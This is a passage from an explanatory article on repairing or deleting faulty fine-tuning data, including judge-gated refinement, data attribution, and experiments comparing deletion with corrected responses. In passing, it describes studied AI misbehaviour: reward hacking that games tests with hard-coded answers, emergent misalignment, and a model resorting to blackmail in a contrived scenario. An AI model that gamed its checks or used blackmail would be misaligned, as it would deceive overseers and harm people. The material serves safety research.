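Models can also miss more errors when a text is presented as their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors either in a model's own unfinished answer or in a message from the user. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training missed nearly two thirds of the errors in their own text that they would have corrected in the user's. Appending the word "Wait" closed most of the gap, which suggests that the models could recognise the errors but didn't check for them. A data pipeline can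 therefore give the critic a fresh prompt and present the response as someone else's work.

### Accepting a revision only if a judge prefers it

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge to every round of self-revision. Using different prompts, a single model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, writes feedback on the current answer, rewrites the answer, and then compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it prefers the new version, it starts the next round from there, up to a limit of ten rounds. Otherwise, it keeps the old version and stops.

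The judge seems to prevent drift. GPT-4, used as an outside evaluator, found little difference between this pipeline and one without a judge after one or two rounds, but with more rounds it preferred the judged version in up to 72.5% of comparisons. The fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time with a judge but only 33% of the time without one, so continued revision without a judge was making the answers worse.

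Other figures in the paper are less convincing than they look. GPT-4 preferred the refined answer to the best of ten fresh samples in 98.4% of cases, and to a single fresh answer in 85% to 89% of cases on three of the datasets. On the one task where a program could check the result, making an acronym from a title, accuracy was 81.2% for refined answers and 74.8% for single fresh ones. That gain is useful but much smaller than the preference figures suggest. Language models tend to favour the same kinds of answers, and a refiner can learn to produce answers that a model judge prefers without becoming more accurate.

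The judge is also least reliable when deciding whether to stop, which is where the loop depends on it most. When Cayir and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the answers in random order, the judge chose the first revision over the original every time. Its consistency fell to 80% within four rounds, and its final decision to stop was close to chance. This does no harm if the last two versions are equally good, but if one contains a subtle new error, the judge can't be relied on to catch it.

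Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on a refined version of the public Tülu collection, rather than the original, raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, from 79.3% to 84.8%. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 88.2% to either 90.5% or 91.8%, as the paper's table and text give different figures. These experiments only compare refined data with unrefined data, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the rewriting.

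### Deciding which rows to repair

Refine-n-Judge puts every answer through at least one round of refinement. In a large collection, repairing only the answers that seem both faulty and fixable takes less work and is often safer.

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple version of this. The UI-Venus model operates apps and websites by looking at screenshots, and its training data includes recorded attempts at tasks, many of them noisy. A large teacher model scores each attempt from 0 to 10 on whether the actions fit what is on the screen and whether the task can be completed. The pipeline keeps attempts that score 7 or more. For those that score 4 to 6, another model rewrites the instruction to match the state in which the attempt ended. The pipeline rebuilds lower-scoring attempts from scratch or discards them.

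The middle approach changes the prompt and keeps the response. If the instruction was to put a large coffee in the basket and the agent added a small one, changing "large" to "small" in the instruction turns the failure into a correct demonstration. This differs from inoculation prompting because the new instruction describes something a user might really want. The approach doesn't suit `Extract`, since no user would want a function that always returns `[1, 3]`.

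After repeated rounds, the share of high-quality attempts rose from 69.7% to 89.7%. This increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the pipeline discarded. If it had discarded none, it would have repaired about two thirds of the faulty attempts, but deleting every attempt that scored below 7 would have raised the share to 100% without repairing any. Ant Group also had people check a sample of the accepted attempts, which is better evidence than the teacher's scores.

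Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate loop for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. For the midtraining stage, a generator turns source material such as papers, code repositories and forum threads into training examples. A verifier compares each candidate with the published answer or derivation where there is one. It also checks candidates independently by running the code, using language-model judges, or seeing whether several solvers agree. The pipeline then accepts the candidate, sends it back for revision or regeneration, or drops it. A cap on retries keeps the pipeline from working too long on examples it can't fix. Different open models do the cleaning, rewriting, solving and checking, so that one model's tendencies don't dominate the data.

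A pipeline for forum questions about the command line shows how the verifier can stay independent. It rewrites each thread as a self-contained question, has a model answer it without seeing the answer the forum accepted, and scores both the rewritten question and the new answer. It keeps answers that reach a valid conclusion by another route, even though a judge that only compared their wording with the accepted answer would reject them.

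In the software tasks that Beam uses for RL, the task description or the test often needs repair. Judges look for descriptions that leak the solution and for tests that check for requirements nobody stated. The pipeline rewrites repairable descriptions and has them judged again. Another judge tries to write incomplete or incorrect code that the tests would accept, which would reveal that the single visible test for `Extract` is inadequate. Adding tests repairs the cause. If only one hacked answer were corrected, the next model could still write the same hack.

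Reflection AI also applies a second review, in which a model answers three questions about each task, three times each. Any valid negative verdict rejects the task. If each call wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, the nine calls would reject $1-0.95^9$, or 37%, of the sound tasks. That loss would be too much for a small dataset, but the company started with several million tasks and wanted about one million.

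The choice between operations can also be an explicit optimisation. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better Datasets Start From RefineLab*, do this for multiple-choice tests. Their system can remove a question, write a new one, or rewrite its wrong options to make it harder or easier. Let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if row $i$ receives operation $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\Delta_{ik}$ the expected gain in quality, $c_{ik}$ the cost in tokens and $B$ the budget. The system solves

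$$\max_{x_{ik}\in\{0,1\}}\sum_{i,k}x_{ik}\Delta_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,k}x_{ik}c_{ik}\le B$$

The system estimates the gains and costs of each operation by trying it on a small batch, then uses the batch average for all rows with the same target. This requires few trials, but rows with the same target get the same estimate whether they are easy to repair or beyond repair.

### The 1,000 rows again

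The filter from the earlier example flags 125 of 1,000 rows, 80 of them bad and 45 good, and misses 20 bad ones. Suppose the developer repairs the 125 flagged rows instead of deleting them. Repair succeeds on 80% of the bad rows and spoils 3% of the good ones. The expected number of bad rows is then

$$20+80\times0.20+45\times0.03=37.35$$

So about 3.7% of the 1,000 rows are bad, compared with 2.3% after deletion. The share is higher even though the reviser fixed 64 rows, because roughly one in seven of the rows it revised is bad. Without a further check, the reviser would have to fix more than 98% of the bad rows to match deletion.

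If the judge checks the 125 repaired rows again with the same error rates, it removes 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. This leaves about 981 rows in the dataset, 2.4% of them bad. The result is almost as clean as with deletion and has about 106 more rows, only three or four of them bad. If repair succeeded on more than 86% of the bad rows, the dataset would be cleaner than with deletion as well as larger.

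| Treatment of the 125 flagged rows | Rows left | Bad rows | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Repair them, no further check | 1,000 | 37 | 3.7% |
| Repair them, then judge them again | 981 | 23 | 2.4% |
| The same, but the judge accepts every failed repair | 995 | 37 | 3.8% |

The third row of the table assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the reviser's, but often they aren't. If the same model criticises, revises and judges, the faults left in failed repairs are likely to be ones it can't detect, as in the version of `Extract` that drops every 2. In the worst case, the judge accepts all the failed repairs and rejects a few good rows, which leaves the dataset slightly worse than if there had been no second check. The surviving errors are also harder for the next filter to find, because they look better than the originals.

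Solving this requires a check that fails in different ways from the model, such as running the code, consulting a reference answer, using an unrelated model or asking a person. More rounds with the same model aren't enough. These checks don't help with the 20 bad rows that the filter missed, because those rows never reach the reviser.

Even the good result may leave too many bad examples in the data. Khalifa and colleagues saw models learn to reward hack after fine-tuning on data with only 1.2% hacks. For that kind of fault, 106 extra rows would hardly justify a higher share of bad examples. The extra rows are worth more when they cover prompts that appear nowhere else in the data, such as dangerous requests for which the model needs to see a good refusal.

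### Written critiques and bare votes

People can guide revisions by explaining what is wrong with a response or by just picking the best of several. Explaining takes longer, so one hopes it leads to better revisions. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tested this at Microsoft on briefs about public companies. They were building reference answers for evaluating models, but the same revisions could serve as training data.

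In one study, 411 finance professionals compared three model-written answers to each of 520 questions, picked the best, and said what they liked and what they would change. A language model then revised the winning answers in two ways. For one revision, it used a summary of the written comments. For the other, it was given only the winning and losing answers and had to infer why the experts preferred the winner. Another 100 professionals rated the winning original and its two revisions, without knowing which was which, for the 50 questions on which the first group had agreed most.

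On a scale of 1 to 10, answers revised from critiques averaged 7.33, those revised from votes 7.29 and the originals 6.87. Both kinds of revision were significantly better than the originals, but the difference between them was negligible. However, the original still scored highest on 18 questions, compared with 22 for the critique version and 10 for the vote version. Critiques tended to produce better organisation and more relevant detail, while votes were better for cutting. In one case, the vote version reduced a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique version kept most of the padding.

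This is weaker evidence against written critiques than it seems. The critiques averaged 12 words on what to improve, and nearly a third of those comments were blank or at most five words long. The vote version also had an advantage, because the reviser could read the rival answers and was told to apply its own knowledge of good practice. The raters judged how useful the briefs were without checking the facts. This matters because an expert can point out a wrong profit figure in a few written words but can't do so with a vote.

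The more practical finding for training data is that revision helped weak answers and hurt strong ones. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average, apparently because unnecessary restructuring made their content less specific. Some of this is a statistical artefact. Each question had only about ten raters, so an original that happened to get harsh raters would seem to improve whatever the reviser did, and one that got lenient raters would seem to get worse. Still, Ling and colleagues sensibly conclude that a pipeline should revise only answers below some level of quality.

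### Free rewriting and restricted edits

A reviser that can make any edit can fix any fault, but it can also add errors, flatten the style or replace an unusual but correct claim with a familiar one. One way to limit this damage is to restrict the edits it can make. *RefineX* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows only deletions from web text used for pretraining, where the usual faults are advertisements, stray links and garbled characters.

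A 72-billion-parameter model first rewrote nearly 5 million documents in full. For each document, the method computed the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn the original into the rewrite, and kept only the deletions. Suppose a page reads "Subscribe now! Water boils at 100 °C" and the model returns "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level". The method keeps the deletion of "Subscribe now!" and discards the insertion of "at sea level", even though the insertion is correct.

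After further filtering, the researchers used the remaining examples, about 2 million, to train a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model writes short commands to remove certain lines, remove a certain string or leave the document alone, and an ordinary program carries them out. Because the model doesn't have to write out the cleaned text, it takes little enough compute to run on a pretraining corpus.

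Bi and colleagues compared the two approaches with DataMan, a model that scores text quality from 1 to 5:

| Original score | Improved by free rewriting | Improved by RefineX | Made worse by free rewriting | Made worse by RefineX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.8% | 42.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 41.2% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 21.3% | 12.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Free rewriting does best on every measure, including damage. But DataMan scores how good a text looks, not whether it is faithful to the original. The large model was instructed only to delete, yet it added between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000, depending on the quality of the original. RefineX added none because its design doesn't allow it to.

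The RefineX researchers also pretrained 750-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of each version of the data. The average score on ten benchmarks was 41.6 with raw text and 42.9 with text cleaned by RefineX. When they first removed poor documents with a model-based filter, the average was 42.0 without RefineX and 44.7 with it, so repairing documents improved the score even after filtering. Freely rewritten text was too expensive to include in this test, so these experiments don't show whether the words added by rewriting would have hurt the model.

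Deleting isn't always safe either, since removing "not" or a caveat can reverse the meaning of a sentence. It also only repairs text that contains something it shouldn't. It can't fix the hacked `Extract`, which needs code that reads the list instead of `return [1, 3]`.

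## Deleting bad rows compared with correcting them

Deletion is hard to beat by the measure used in the arithmetic for repair, the number of bad rows left in a dataset. But a cleaner dataset doesn't always produce the well-behaved model that developers want. In several experiments from 2026, deleting suspect rows barely changed the trained model, while keeping the prompts and replacing the responses changed it a good deal.

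The argument for deletion seems too obvious to spell out, but it has three premises:

1. The unwanted behaviour comes from particular rows in the training set.
2. Some method can find those rows.
3. A model trained without them won't have the behaviour.

When all three are true, deletion works very well. But any of them can fail, and the developer can't detect this from the number of rows a filter removes.

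### A case where deletion works

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) first tried their tools on an easy problem. They mixed 6,000 rows of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chat rows and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Its EM rate, the share of its answers to open-ended test questions that a judge called misaligned, was 18.72%. They then used several methods to score every row by how much it seemed to contribute to the misalignment. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 highest-scoring rows and trained again on the rest.

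| Method that chose the 6,000 rows | Bad rows deleted | Bad share of the remaining rows | EM rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 50% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC (gradients) | 4,249 | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 32% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% | 0.00% |

The judge scored each row against a description of the behaviour, and deleting rows by its scores worked as well as deleting them by the true labels. It missed 163 bad rows, apparently too few to matter here. Random deletion also cut the EM rate by a quarter without changing the share of bad rows, so some of the improvement in the table's other results probably comes from training on less data.

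This setting suits deletion because half the data was bad, all of it came from one source, and reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. Khalifa and colleagues' number game also suited deletion, because a program could identify every hack.

### Finding the rows

The gradient and activation methods in the table are forms of data attribution, which estimates how much each training row contributed to something the model does. The exact way to find out is to delete the row, train again and compare, but that takes one training run per row. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained model. Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's loss on a set of bad answers, so that a higher value means the model is less likely to give them. For a row $z$ with training loss $\ell(z,\theta)$, in a set of $N$ rows,

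$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the weights after training without $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If learning from $z$ moves the weights in a direction that also makes the bad answers more likely, the result is positive, and deleting $z$ should help. $H$ is far too large to compute for a language model. EK-FAC approximates it, and the methods that need the least compute leave it out and just compare the two gradients.

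The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Rosser and Lee trained it on made-up responses that either showed the behaviour strongly or didn't show it at all, then ran it on the training rows. Their activation method tests whether fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a row in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

These scores can be badly wrong. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested several attribution methods on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. For each test, Epifano deleted a group of 685 rows, retrained the model, and checked whether the group's summed scores predicted how much less likely a set of misaligned answers became. The selected method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effect on the ten groups used to develop the methods, but −0.05 on twenty new groups.

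The second test could hardly have succeeded. The fresh groups were random samples from a mixture that was half bad, so each contained about 342 bad rows, give or take 13, and groups that similar should have similar effects. Even the true labels had a correlation of only 0.04 with the outcome, and 67 of the 71 misaligned answers concerned a single question about gender roles. The result does show that a good score on development data means little, but it doesn't establish that attribution fails whenever groups really differ.

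The 685 rows ranked highest by the selected attribution method included 159 harmless ones, while a language-model judge's top 685 included one. Correcting the judge's rows also left a lower EM rate than correcting the attribution method's rows, 22.3% compared with 25.1%. The attribution stage took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, while the judge cost a few dollars.

At least one study found attribution more effective. Epifano, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) deleted the medical rows that influence functions ranked highest, which lowered EM about as much as deleting rows that a safety classifier flagged. Since attribution only matched a method that reads the text, there is little reason to compute gradients for faults that a judge can recognise.

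Attribution is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, describes an analysis of Olmo's preference data that found a cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Preference training had made the model more willing to write such stories, a behaviour nobody would have written a judge's rubric to detect. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents this kind of discovery as a main advantage of the method. But deleting the rows associated with a behaviour may not remove it.

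### Behaviours that survive deletion

Rosser and Lee's main experiment used ordinary training data instead of deliberately poisoned data. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 rows, a 1% sample of its public SFT data. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

They then picked seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the midtrained one. The fine-tuned model used more bold type, presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks, leaned liberal, gave answers friendlier to the Chinese Communist Party, told upset users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. For each behaviour, they ranked the training rows with every method, deleted the top 10%, or 25% in another run, and retrained.

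Targeted deletion reliably reduced only one of the seven behaviours, refusal. For the other six, it generally worked no better than deleting the same number of rows at random. One exception among the runs, a probe for ethical frameworks, seemed to work only because that model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

The persistence of "your feelings are valid" is especially odd. Only about 50 rows, or about 0.2%, contain "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Each method deleted 2,500 rows, yet the model still told people their feelings were valid as often as before.

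The methods might have missed the rows responsible for these behaviours, but it seems more likely that no small set of rows was responsible. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model on coding problems alone, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Some behaviours were weaker in this model, and refusal didn't increase. Adding back the rows that the judge or the probe had linked to refusal brought refusal back, so the first premise does hold for refusal.

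Editing the rows was also tested. Bold type is easy to find, so every bold marker could be stripped from the training data, but the model still used bold in as many of its answers as before. This result counts against correcting bad rows as well as deleting them.

One reader of the post reported a quick replication, done with an AI system, in which removing bold from the right rows did help. The starting model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle faults, and the difference may come from the choice of questions. The bold result is striking enough to take seriously, but it needs a proper replication.

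Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly elicits these behaviours rather than teaching them. On this account, the midtrained model can already write as various assistant characters, each with its own habits. Fine-tuning on almost any set of helpful answers makes the model adopt one of those characters more consistently, including its habits. Deleting the rows that display a habit wouldn't help, because training on the remaining rows would still make the model adopt the character.

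Two tests give some direct evidence that the midtrained model could already produce most of these behaviours. In the first, starting its reasoning with "Okay, " moved all seven behaviours except refusal towards the fine-tuned model's level without further training, and closed the gap entirely for some. In the second, the researchers cut off a fine-tuned model's response just before the behaviour appeared and had the midtrained model continue. For most behaviours, it continued as the fine-tuned model had. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning taught those two.

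If fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings, however, deleting the responsible rows should have reduced that behaviour, as it did for refusal, but it didn't. Perhaps the model learned it from many rows that never mention feelings, each with a small effect, which is the other explanation Rosser and Lee consider.

O'Brien, a safety researcher who commented on the post, noted that much of Olmo's midtraining already consists of structured reasoning data similar to the final SFT data. Deleting rows from the last stage therefore leaves near-copies in an earlier one. To address this, the researchers repeated part of the experiment on a version of the model without midtraining, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to act like an assistant. Deletion worked somewhat better in this version, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. A developer who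 deletes examples of a behaviour from one stage should check whether the model already has that behaviour before the stage begins.

The experiment also imitated real fine-tuning on a small scale. The researchers' model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. Most of the behaviours were matters of style or opinion, and dangerous behaviour might respond differently. These results provide little evidence about filtering pretraining text, which is a separate question.

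### New responses to the same prompts

Fine-tuning data also seems to matter a lot for the safety of commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT, and finds them very similar on a range of safety tests. If that holds, filtering SFT data ought to be a powerful way to improve safety.

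In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who also supervised Rosser and Lee's work, investigated why filtering often fails. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Olmo 3 showed none of these traits after its own SFT, which made it a useful comparison.

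The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, paired with responses from different teacher models. The model became confused about dates and willing to blackmail when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original responses, which other models had written. The prompts were the same, so these two traits came largely from the responses. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher.

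They then looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date. The experiment compared several ways of treating them:

| Responses on the 734 date prompts | Responses on all other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

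The pattern was the same for blackmail, where the group was 540 prompts that led to role-play. In both cases, deleting the group had almost no effect, but new responses to the same prompts removed the trait.

An analogy from Google DeepMind helps explain why deletion and attribution can both fail when many rows teach the same trait. Attribution methods usually predict the effect of removing a few rows, which works when the behaviour depends on those few. But suppose 1,000 rows support a trait and any 200 of them are enough to teach it. Deleting one row changes nothing, so a perfectly accurate attribution method scores every row zero. Deleting 700 changes nothing either, since the remaining 300 are enough. Replacing the responses in those 700 can work, because the new responses teach something else.

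Real traits are probably less tidy than that. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini data. Blackmail increased with less Gemini data, though the results were noisier. Using Gemini's responses on 89 refusal prompts, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough to increase it.

The blackmail results have another possible explanation, which doesn't apply to date confusion. Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity, so training Gemini on Olmo's responses might remove the trait by making Gemini less capable. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because Gemini trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions and was still the least likely to use it.

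Swapping teachers isn't quite correction, however, because nobody checked whether Olmo's responses were better, only whether they came from a model without the trait. Developers can't learn from the experiment what a replacement response needs to contain.

### The same bad rows, deleted or corrected

Epifano compares deletion with correction by applying each to the same bad rows, chosen in advance. The training set had 6,849 rows of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless chat rows. Epifano selected 1,712 of the bad rows, a quarter of them, at random. One version of the training set kept these rows unchanged, another omitted them, and a third replaced each bad answer with a correct answer to the same question.

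A smaller Gemini model wrote the replacements, with instructions to give accurate, safe and substantive advice in the original's format and tone and within 25% of its length. These constraints rule out some trivial explanations of the results, such as the correct answers being longer or mostly saying "see a doctor". The judge's average score for bad advice fell from 81.0 out of 100 to 1.7, although a few replacements still scored high.

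Epifano trained a very small LoRA adapter on one layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using three random seeds for each version. The seeds set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the rows. The model then answered each of 56 open-ended questions 20 times, and a judge scored the answers. The EM rate is the share of coherent answers that the judge rated clearly misaligned.

With all the bad rows in place, the EM rate was 28.5%. Deleting a quarter of them lowered it to 26.8%, and correcting the same quarter lowered it to 19.5%. At half the bad rows, the gap was wider still:

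| Share of bad rows treated | Bad share of the data after deletion | EM rate after deletion | Bad share of the data after correction | EM rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 28.4% | 45% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 43% | 26.8% | 38% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 26.3% | 25% | 14.1% |

(The bad shares follow from the row counts and treat every replacement as good.)

Correction leaves a lower share of bad rows than deletion because it keeps the total number of rows the same. The fixed training length adds to this advantage. Every model trained for 857 steps, so after deletion the model went through the shorter dataset slightly more than once. As a result, deleting a quarter of the bad rows reduced the bad examples seen during training by only about 14%.

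That handicap can't explain the whole result. The model trained on about 4,600 bad examples when half the bad rows were deleted, and about 5,100 when a quarter were corrected. Correction also left a higher share of bad examples, yet the EM rate was 19.5%, compared with 26.3% after deletion. The good answers must therefore be lowering the EM rate by more than the removal of bad ones would alone.

The corrections also improved the model's medical advice. On 200 medical questions not used in training, correcting a quarter of the bad rows raised the judge's average score by 17.3 points over the untouched mixture and by 12.9 over deletion. Multiple-choice medical tests did not show the effect of either the bad data or the corrections. All the models checked scored within one point of the original model on every pooled benchmark, while the quality of their written answers varied by more than fifty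 points.

With three seeds, only large effects are clear. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between two treatments and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference across seeds, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d\;\pm\;4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt 3}$$

or about two and a half standard deviations either way. For deleting a quarter of the bad rows, the interval runs from a fall of 5.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.0, so a modest benefit from deletion remains possible. For the advantage of correction over deletion, it runs from 1.5 to 13.2 points. The direction is fairly secure but the size isn't. At the 10% dose, even the direction is uncertain.

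The ordering held in other settings. On Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, correcting a quarter of the bad medical rows beat deleting them by 5.1 points. With risky financial advice on the original Qwen model, the difference was 14.9 points, though the interval was wide.

Deletion looks much worse here than in Rosser and Lee's finance experiment, but the results are compatible. Rosser and Lee's judge deleted 97% of the bad rows, while Epifano deliberately left at least half of them in place. Deletion can work when it removes almost all the bad rows. If the filter misses many rows of the same kind, correcting the answers in the rows it did find is more useful than deleting them.

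### Correction, or just more good data

Replacing an answer removes a bad example and adds a good one, and perhaps only the addition matters. If so, a developer could delete the bad rows and add good rows anywhere else in the dataset. Epifano considers this the strongest objection to the main result, and several of the controls at least partly support it.

The content of the replacement seems to matter. When the rewriter reworded 10% of the bad answers but kept their claims, the EM rate was 29.6%, no better than leaving them alone. Using correct answers from the original dataset instead brought it to 25.1%, close to the 24.8% for newly written corrections. The benefit therefore probably doesn't come from new wording alone, though three seeds are too few to rule out small differences in either comparison.

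Epifano then tested whether the correct answers had to be on the same prompts as the bad ones. After deleting a quarter of the bad rows, Epifano added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The EM rate was 23.1%, compared with 26.8% for deletion alone and 19.5% for correcting the answers to the original prompts. Over six seeds, the EM rate with the new rows averaged 3.8 points lower than with deletion alone and 5.1 points higher than with correction. The gap to correction was statistically clear in the first three seeds but not in the second three.

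Good medical data helps whether it answers new prompts or corrects bad answers to old ones, though correcting probably helps a bit more. This may be because corrections teach the model a better response to the old prompts, while new rows give it no answers to those prompts to copy. But Epifano didn't isolate that mechanism, and the evidence for the extra benefit is weaker than the evidence that good data helps in general.

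Another control supports the same conclusion. Correcting 685 random rows from the whole mixture, about half of which were already harmless, gave an EM rate of 25.7%, while correcting 685 bad rows gave 24.8%. If fixing bad answers were all that mattered, correcting random rows should have had about half the effect of correcting bad rows. It had roughly three quarters of the effect, although the comparison is rough because there were so few seeds.

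Good answers from quite different fields also help. Epifano replaced the deleted rows with answers to Stack Exchange questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The original human answers had almost no effect, leaving an EM rate of 26.3%, but versions rewritten by a model brought it down to 21.8%. Telling the model to be especially careful and avoid harm lowered the rate by less than one more percentage point, a difference too small to matter by the study's standard.

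Surprisingly, model-written answers about bicycles did more to counter bad medical advice than human-written ones. This fits Rosser and Lee's idea that fine-tuning calls up a character, since a model's answers may resemble a helpful assistant's more than forum posts do, but nobody tested this explanation here. Adding the carefully written off-topic rows without deleting anything lowered the EM rate to 22.7% but did not clearly improve the quality of the medical advice, so getting good medical answers still requires training on good medical examples.

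The reward-hacking version of the experiment is the closest to the `Extract` example. It used 605 rows that showed how to exploit the way a task is graded, mixed with the same number of harmless rows. Fine-tuning on this mix raised the model's hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5, on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting a quarter of the hacks left the score almost unchanged. Replacing that quarter with honest answers to the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points compared with deletion, and honest answers to other tasks worked just as well.

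This result fell just 0.34 points short of the threshold Epifano had set in advance, which was to undo at least half of the increase in hacking. Epifano therefore classes the result as unresolved, which is strict but proper. The dataset also left out 100 coding tasks because they had no honest answers to use as replacements. Correction needs such answers, which may not exist for hard software problems.

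A third option is to keep a bad row but mask part of it, so that the model isn't trained on those tokens. Epifano, Masud and Parvez (2026) masked the tokens in bad medical rows that attribution linked most strongly to EM, and reported large reductions in EM. Slinko and colleagues did something similar with the bad steps of failed coding attempts. Masking doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it should be compared directly with correction, which neither study does.

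### Repairing a model that has already learned the behaviour

A developer may discover the bad rows only after training. Starting again without them can be expensive, and a short round of further training is cheaper. Epifano took the models trained on the untouched mixture, with an EM rate of 28.5%, and trained them for another 107 steps on 1,712 rows of one kind:

| Extra training data | EM rate afterwards |
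|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the bad rows' prompts | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |

Corrections and correct answers to new questions worked equally well here, so a developer who knows the subject of the bad rows doesn't have to find the rows themselves. Ordinary chat also halved the EM rate, so the benefit specific to medical corrections is the 12.5-point difference from chat, not the full fall from 28.5%.

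The three sets had the same number of rows and similar response lengths. Similar lengths matter because *An Emergent Mirage* found that much of an apparently quick cure disappeared once response lengths were equal. The training losses may explain why medical answers did better. The model's loss on ordinary chat started low and hardly moved, while its loss on correct medical answers started high and fell steadily. The model already predicted chat well, so it had less to learn from chat.

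Both sets of medical answers left a much lower EM rate than the 14.1% left by correcting half the bad rows before training. This doesn't show that repair after training is the better method, because the repair rows came last, with no bad rows mixed in to counteract them. Nobody has tested whether the effect survives further training. A model can also pass ordinary test questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues showed, and Epifano didn't check for this in any of the experiments.

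All of these results come from one independent researcher, who used tiny adapters on models of 12 to 14 billion parameters and planted bad data that was easy to separate from the rest. The researcher chose the comparisons and statistical rules before the runs, which makes the paper more trustworthy than most small studies. But the numbers, and even the ordering, may not hold for full fine-tuning or RL.

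### Swapping preference labels

Mislabeled pairs in preference data are especially easy to correct, because the developer can swap "chosen" and "rejected" without writing new text. The results of swapping labels are more mixed.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that appeared naturally in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. According to the interpretability company Goodfire's page about the work, the model refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO when they included a formatting instruction. Epifano reports that swapping the labels of the pairs ranked as most responsible reduced this behaviour more than deleting them did, but only at the largest of three intervention sizes.

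Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for contradictory labels across Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. Their method needs no extra training. It puts a similar preference pair in the prompt as an example and measures how this changes a model's confidence in the recorded label:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\log P(y_i\mid x_j,y_j,x_i)-\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a conversation with its two responses, $y_i$ is the one people preferred, and $(x_j,y_j)$ is a similar pair with its label. The method averages this over the 15 most similar pairs. A strongly negative average suggests the label conflicts with those of its neighbours. A strongly positive average is also suspicious, because it usually means the model gave the label a very low probability when it had no examples.

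The researchers flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs this way and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review them. Gemini rated 32.4% of the flagged pairs as faulty, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. The method therefore finds errors at about twice the rate of random selection, but deleting every flagged pair would also remove many sound ones.

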